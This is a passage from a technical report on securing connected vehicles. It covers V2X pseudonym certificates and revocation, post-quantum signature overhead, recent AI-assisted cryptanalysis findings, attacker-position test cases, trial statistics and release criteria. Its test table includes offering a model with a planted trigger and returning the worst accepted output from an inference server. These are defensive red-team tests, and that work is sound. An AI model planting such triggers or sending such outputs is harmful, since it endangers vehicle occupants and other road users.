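Signed updates protect the update channel but not the training data. None of these measures helps against a spoofed sensor or a hostile inference server, so the onboard checks need the most thorough testing against those two threats.

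### Certificates for cars that have never met

A car broadcasts to vehicles it has had no contact with, so it cannot first agree on a key with each of them and signs every message instead. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the US rules, under which a car sends ten messages a second and includes its full certificate in every fifth one. The others contain an 8-byte digest that identifies the certificate. A car that has just come into range may therefore wait up to half a second before it can verify the sender's messages.

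If a car used a single permanent certificate, anyone with a few radio receivers could track it. Cars therefore use pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identity, and change them often. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, present a US design in which each car has at least 20 certificates valid for the same week and might switch every five minutes. An earlier trial gave each certificate its own five-minute period, which requires 105,120 certificates per car each year, most of which expire unused while the car is parked.

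Having 20 valid certificates lets one compromised car pose as 20 cars. That is enough to create the false queues that misled the simulated traffic signal in Cologne. A security chip that limits certificate switches to one every few minutes would make this much harder.

If the central authority decides that a car is misbehaving, it adds the car to a revocation list, and receivers reject the car's messages. In Brecht and colleagues' design, one entry covers all of a car's certificates from then on without exposing those it used earlier.

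*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* points out that a car can meet an attacker and leave radio range before the revocation list arrives. *IPEK* (2026), a scheme that scores each vehicle's trustworthiness, takes at least 100 seconds to revoke a car because the car's score must stay low for three rounds, 50 seconds apart. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each, with a radio range of 450 metres, are in contact for only about 32 seconds. Requiring fewer rounds would speed up revocation, but the scheme would revoke more honest cars after a brief dip in their scores.

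*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes a different approach, in which the authority orders trusted hardware in the misbehaving car to delete the car's pseudonyms. An attacker who controls the car's radio might be able to block the order. *CATS* (2025) uses certificates that expire within 24 hours, which limits the damage without a deletion order but requires cars to fetch new certificates often.

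Brecht and colleagues also based their design on a risk assessment that covered only warnings to drivers. In that assessment, hacking the certificate system was judged to pose no direct risk to life. That conclusion doesn't apply to a platoon, so a maker that uses these certificates for vehicle control needs a new assessment.

### Longer signatures on a narrow channel

A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature that the V2V standard requires. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist such computers, but their signatures are much longer. This hardly matters on the van's mobile link, where the two sides need signatures only when they set up the trip key. V2V messages share a narrow radio channel, and the US deployment profile limits each one to 2,481 bytes. Sizes below are in bytes and follow from Abrar and colleagues' figures:

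| Algorithm | Signature | Message with digest | Message with full certificate | Fits the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 139 | 301 | Yes |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 741 | 1,735 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2,495 | 3,904 | No |
| SPHINCS+-128s | 7,856 | 7,931 | 8,060 | No |

Falcon-512 fits, but in simulation it was reliable only in very light traffic. Safety functions need 90% of messages to arrive. At a junction with a clear line of sight, Falcon reached that level only at 10 vehicles per kilometre, while ECDSA did so at up to 30. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, 95.4% of ECDSA messages arrived, compared with 79.9% of Falcon messages. A Falcon message usually takes up four of the channel's ten parts, twice as many as an ECDSA message, so transmissions collide more often. Messages that arrived took about 52 milliseconds on average with either algorithm. Where buildings blocked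 the line of sight, neither algorithm was reliable enough.

These results cover one junction, and the simulation left out retransmissions, which the standard permits. It also let Falcon messages with a full certificate use 70% of the channel, although under the standard they would need all of it. Abrar and colleagues could not check the results on the road because no commercial radio unit yet supports post-quantum algorithms in its production software.

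The transition to post-quantum signatures adds traffic if cars send an old and a new signature together. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) cites earlier work in which channel capacity halved once about 30% of vehicles supported such hybrid signatures, even with Falcon-512. Splitting a long message into packets also makes it less reliable. *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026) reports that with 1% packet loss, a message split into three packets fails about 3% of the time, and one split into 23 packets fails about 21% of the time.

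Two proposals save space in other ways. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) adds post-quantum protection only to the certificate, which raises a car's traffic from 700 to 1,301 bytes per half second. Ordinary messages stay at about 122 bytes, too short to hold any of the post-quantum signatures in the table, so an attacker who could break elliptic-curve cryptography could still forge them. In *SALT-V* (2025), a car signs an initial message and then attaches short tags, revealing the key for each tag a little later. A receiver has to wait for that key unless it has already verified the sender.

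### What the December 2026 statement means for vehicles

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but the companies name no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, three days earlier, US agencies had also seen no "immediate and widespread threat". These sources do not establish whether ECDSA or other signatures used in vehicles are affected.

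Separate results that Anthropic released in November concern Falcon's family of algorithms, which rely on structured lattices, a type of mathematical grid. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that Falcon's strength needs reassessing but no practical attack exists. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each one quick to replace. Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature that no production system depended on.

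Carmakers should therefore expect to replace algorithms during a vehicle's life, which Abrar and colleagues put at nearly 15 years. If Falcon-512 turns out to be weak, V2V has no obvious substitute, because the other post-quantum schemes in the table don't fit the channel. In its December advice, the US National Security Agency treats replaceability as equal in importance to strength, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The agency tells operators to list the algorithms they use and set priorities for equipment they cannot update.

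A vehicle's security chips need spare memory and computing power for larger keys, and each message format needs a field that names the algorithm. Vehicles must refuse algorithms that the maker has withdrawn, or an attacker could choose the weakest one. The maker should first replace the keys that verify software updates, because it will need updates to replace everything else. Some designs need more than a new signature. For example, a car in Brecht and colleagues' system uses a method based on elliptic curves to obtain thousands of certificates from a single request, so that method would need a redesign.

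### One test for each attacker position

A test plan should include at least one case for each position from which someone could attack. Every test should run the complete driving loop, from sensor to movement, and record what happens at each stage.

| Position | Test case | Sign of trouble in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Let the measured charge level drift slowly away from the truth | Charge does not match the current drawn |
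| In-vehicle network | Send false readings from the diagnostic socket, then flood the bus | Invalid tags, duplicate counters, late messages |
| Telematics unit | Hold back, reorder and resend messages from a modem that testers control | Counters that jump or repeat |
| Radio and network path | Delay every message to just below the timeout, then block the link | Message ages bunched below the limit |
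| Back-end interface | Submit a state for one van from another customer's account | Account and vehicle do not match |
| Inference server | Return the worst output that the vehicle accepts | Replies differ from those of a clean copy of the model |
| Return path | Send an old command, and one meant for another van | The vehicle received a command that the server never logged |
| Update and training pipeline | Offer an outdated image, and a test model with a planted trigger | Unlisted version, or actions that change when one object appears |
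| Another vehicle with valid credentials | Report a consistent but false position, under several pseudonyms | Own sensors disagree, or several "cars" share one signal source |

To make these signs visible, the vehicle should log each message's counter, measurement time, arrival time and signing key. For each decision, it should also log the model version, the policy's input and output, the result of the onboard check and the command that reached the actuator. Investigators need the actuator command to tell whether the check stopped a false command or let it move the vehicle. Storing every camera image would take too much space, so the vehicle can keep a hash of each image and save full recordings only around rejected commands.

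The testers should know how the defences work and have time to adapt. For example, PoseGuard, which detects false objects in shared perception, missed most attacks once the attacker stopped amplifying the false features. Bhemavarapu (2025), in *Cybersecurity for Autonomous Vehicles*, recommends testers with full, partial and no knowledge of the system. Those with full knowledge matter most, because a determined attacker can take apart a car and study it.

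Testers should judge a test by its physical results, such as the smallest gap, lane departures, collisions, time spent stopped in a live lane, and fuel or charge lost. Model accuracy is a poor substitute, because many errors do little harm and a small one can cause a collision.

Testers should also combine faults. Nine positions give 36 pairs, few enough to try each at least once in simulation. The most important pairs are those that could defeat both a command and its check, such as a false speed from the server and a false distance from the radar. The plan should also include ordinary problems, such as heavy rain, a dirty camera or a power cut, because an attacker can wait for one to occur.

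The vehicle, the copy of the back end and the attack equipment may be at different sites. *Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)* (Dean, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that connects separate facilities, though not for vehicles. It evaluates such environments by how well researchers can control them, observe them, repeat an experiment and reproduce the real system. Delays ranged from 5.63 milliseconds between local computers to 147 milliseconds between distant ones. A delay close to the longer figure made the small robot car miss its stop signs, so the test environment could cause a failure that testers attribute to the attack. Testers should measure the environment's delay before they begin.

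### How little a clean run proves

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The simulated car with selective cloud advice finished its 40 tasks without a crash, but its true crash rate under those conditions could still be as high as 7.2%. Only ten of the tasks involved a lane closure, where the advice mattered most, and the upper limit for those is 26%.

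| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

The maker has to fix the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until it gets a result that looks good will eventually get one. Even the third row's failure rate of 0.1% per trip would mean three failures a day if 1,000 vans each made three trips a day.

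The formula assumes that the trials represent the conditions the vehicle will face. Repeating the same simulated scenario with the same settings adds no evidence, and a run of randomly chosen attacks without a failure gives little evidence that the vehicle can withstand an attacker who picks the worst one. Testers should therefore also search for failures, for instance by training an attacker against the complete system, and report how long they searched. Thousands of trials are practical only in simulation, so the maker must show that the simulator predicts what a real vehicle does in a smaller number of track tests. Earlier results may not apply after the model or an onboard limit changes.

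### What to ask for before release

Before approving a function that depends on outside data, a reviewer should ask for:

- the data path of that function, with the key that protects each hand-over and the component that checks it
- results for every attacker position and for combined faults, with the number of trials, all failures and the software version
- the worst output that the vehicle accepts, and a recording of what happens when it arrives as late as the timeout allows
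- a full trip with the cloud disconnected, including the stop if the vehicle cannot finish
- false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, and the share of commands that the onboard check wrongly rejects
- proof that the maker can revoke a key, replace an algorithm and withdraw a model on a vehicle already in service
- a list of the attacks that succeeded, with the reason for accepting each remaining risk.

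If the tests found no successful attacks, the reviewer should suspect that the tests were inadequate. If the maker cannot supply results from the disconnected trip or from the test with the worst output, the function is not ready for release, no matter how good its average performance is.

After release, the operator should keep monitoring the signs in the test table and compare them with normal values from before release. Suppose the onboard checks in a fleet of 1,000 vans normally reject 100 commands a day. If the rejections are independent, the daily total should usually vary by about 10, so the operator should investigate a total of 150. An attack on one van might add only three rejections, too few to notice in the fleet's total, so the operator also needs a count for each vehicle. A sudden fall in rejections should be checked too, because someone may have disabled the check.

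The operator should track how long revoked keys remain usable, how many vehicles run each model version, and how often vehicles stop in live lanes. It also needs a tested way to switch off the remote function without stopping the vehicles, and staff authorized to use it at night. Regular drills on a few vehicles will show whether this shutoff still works after software updates.
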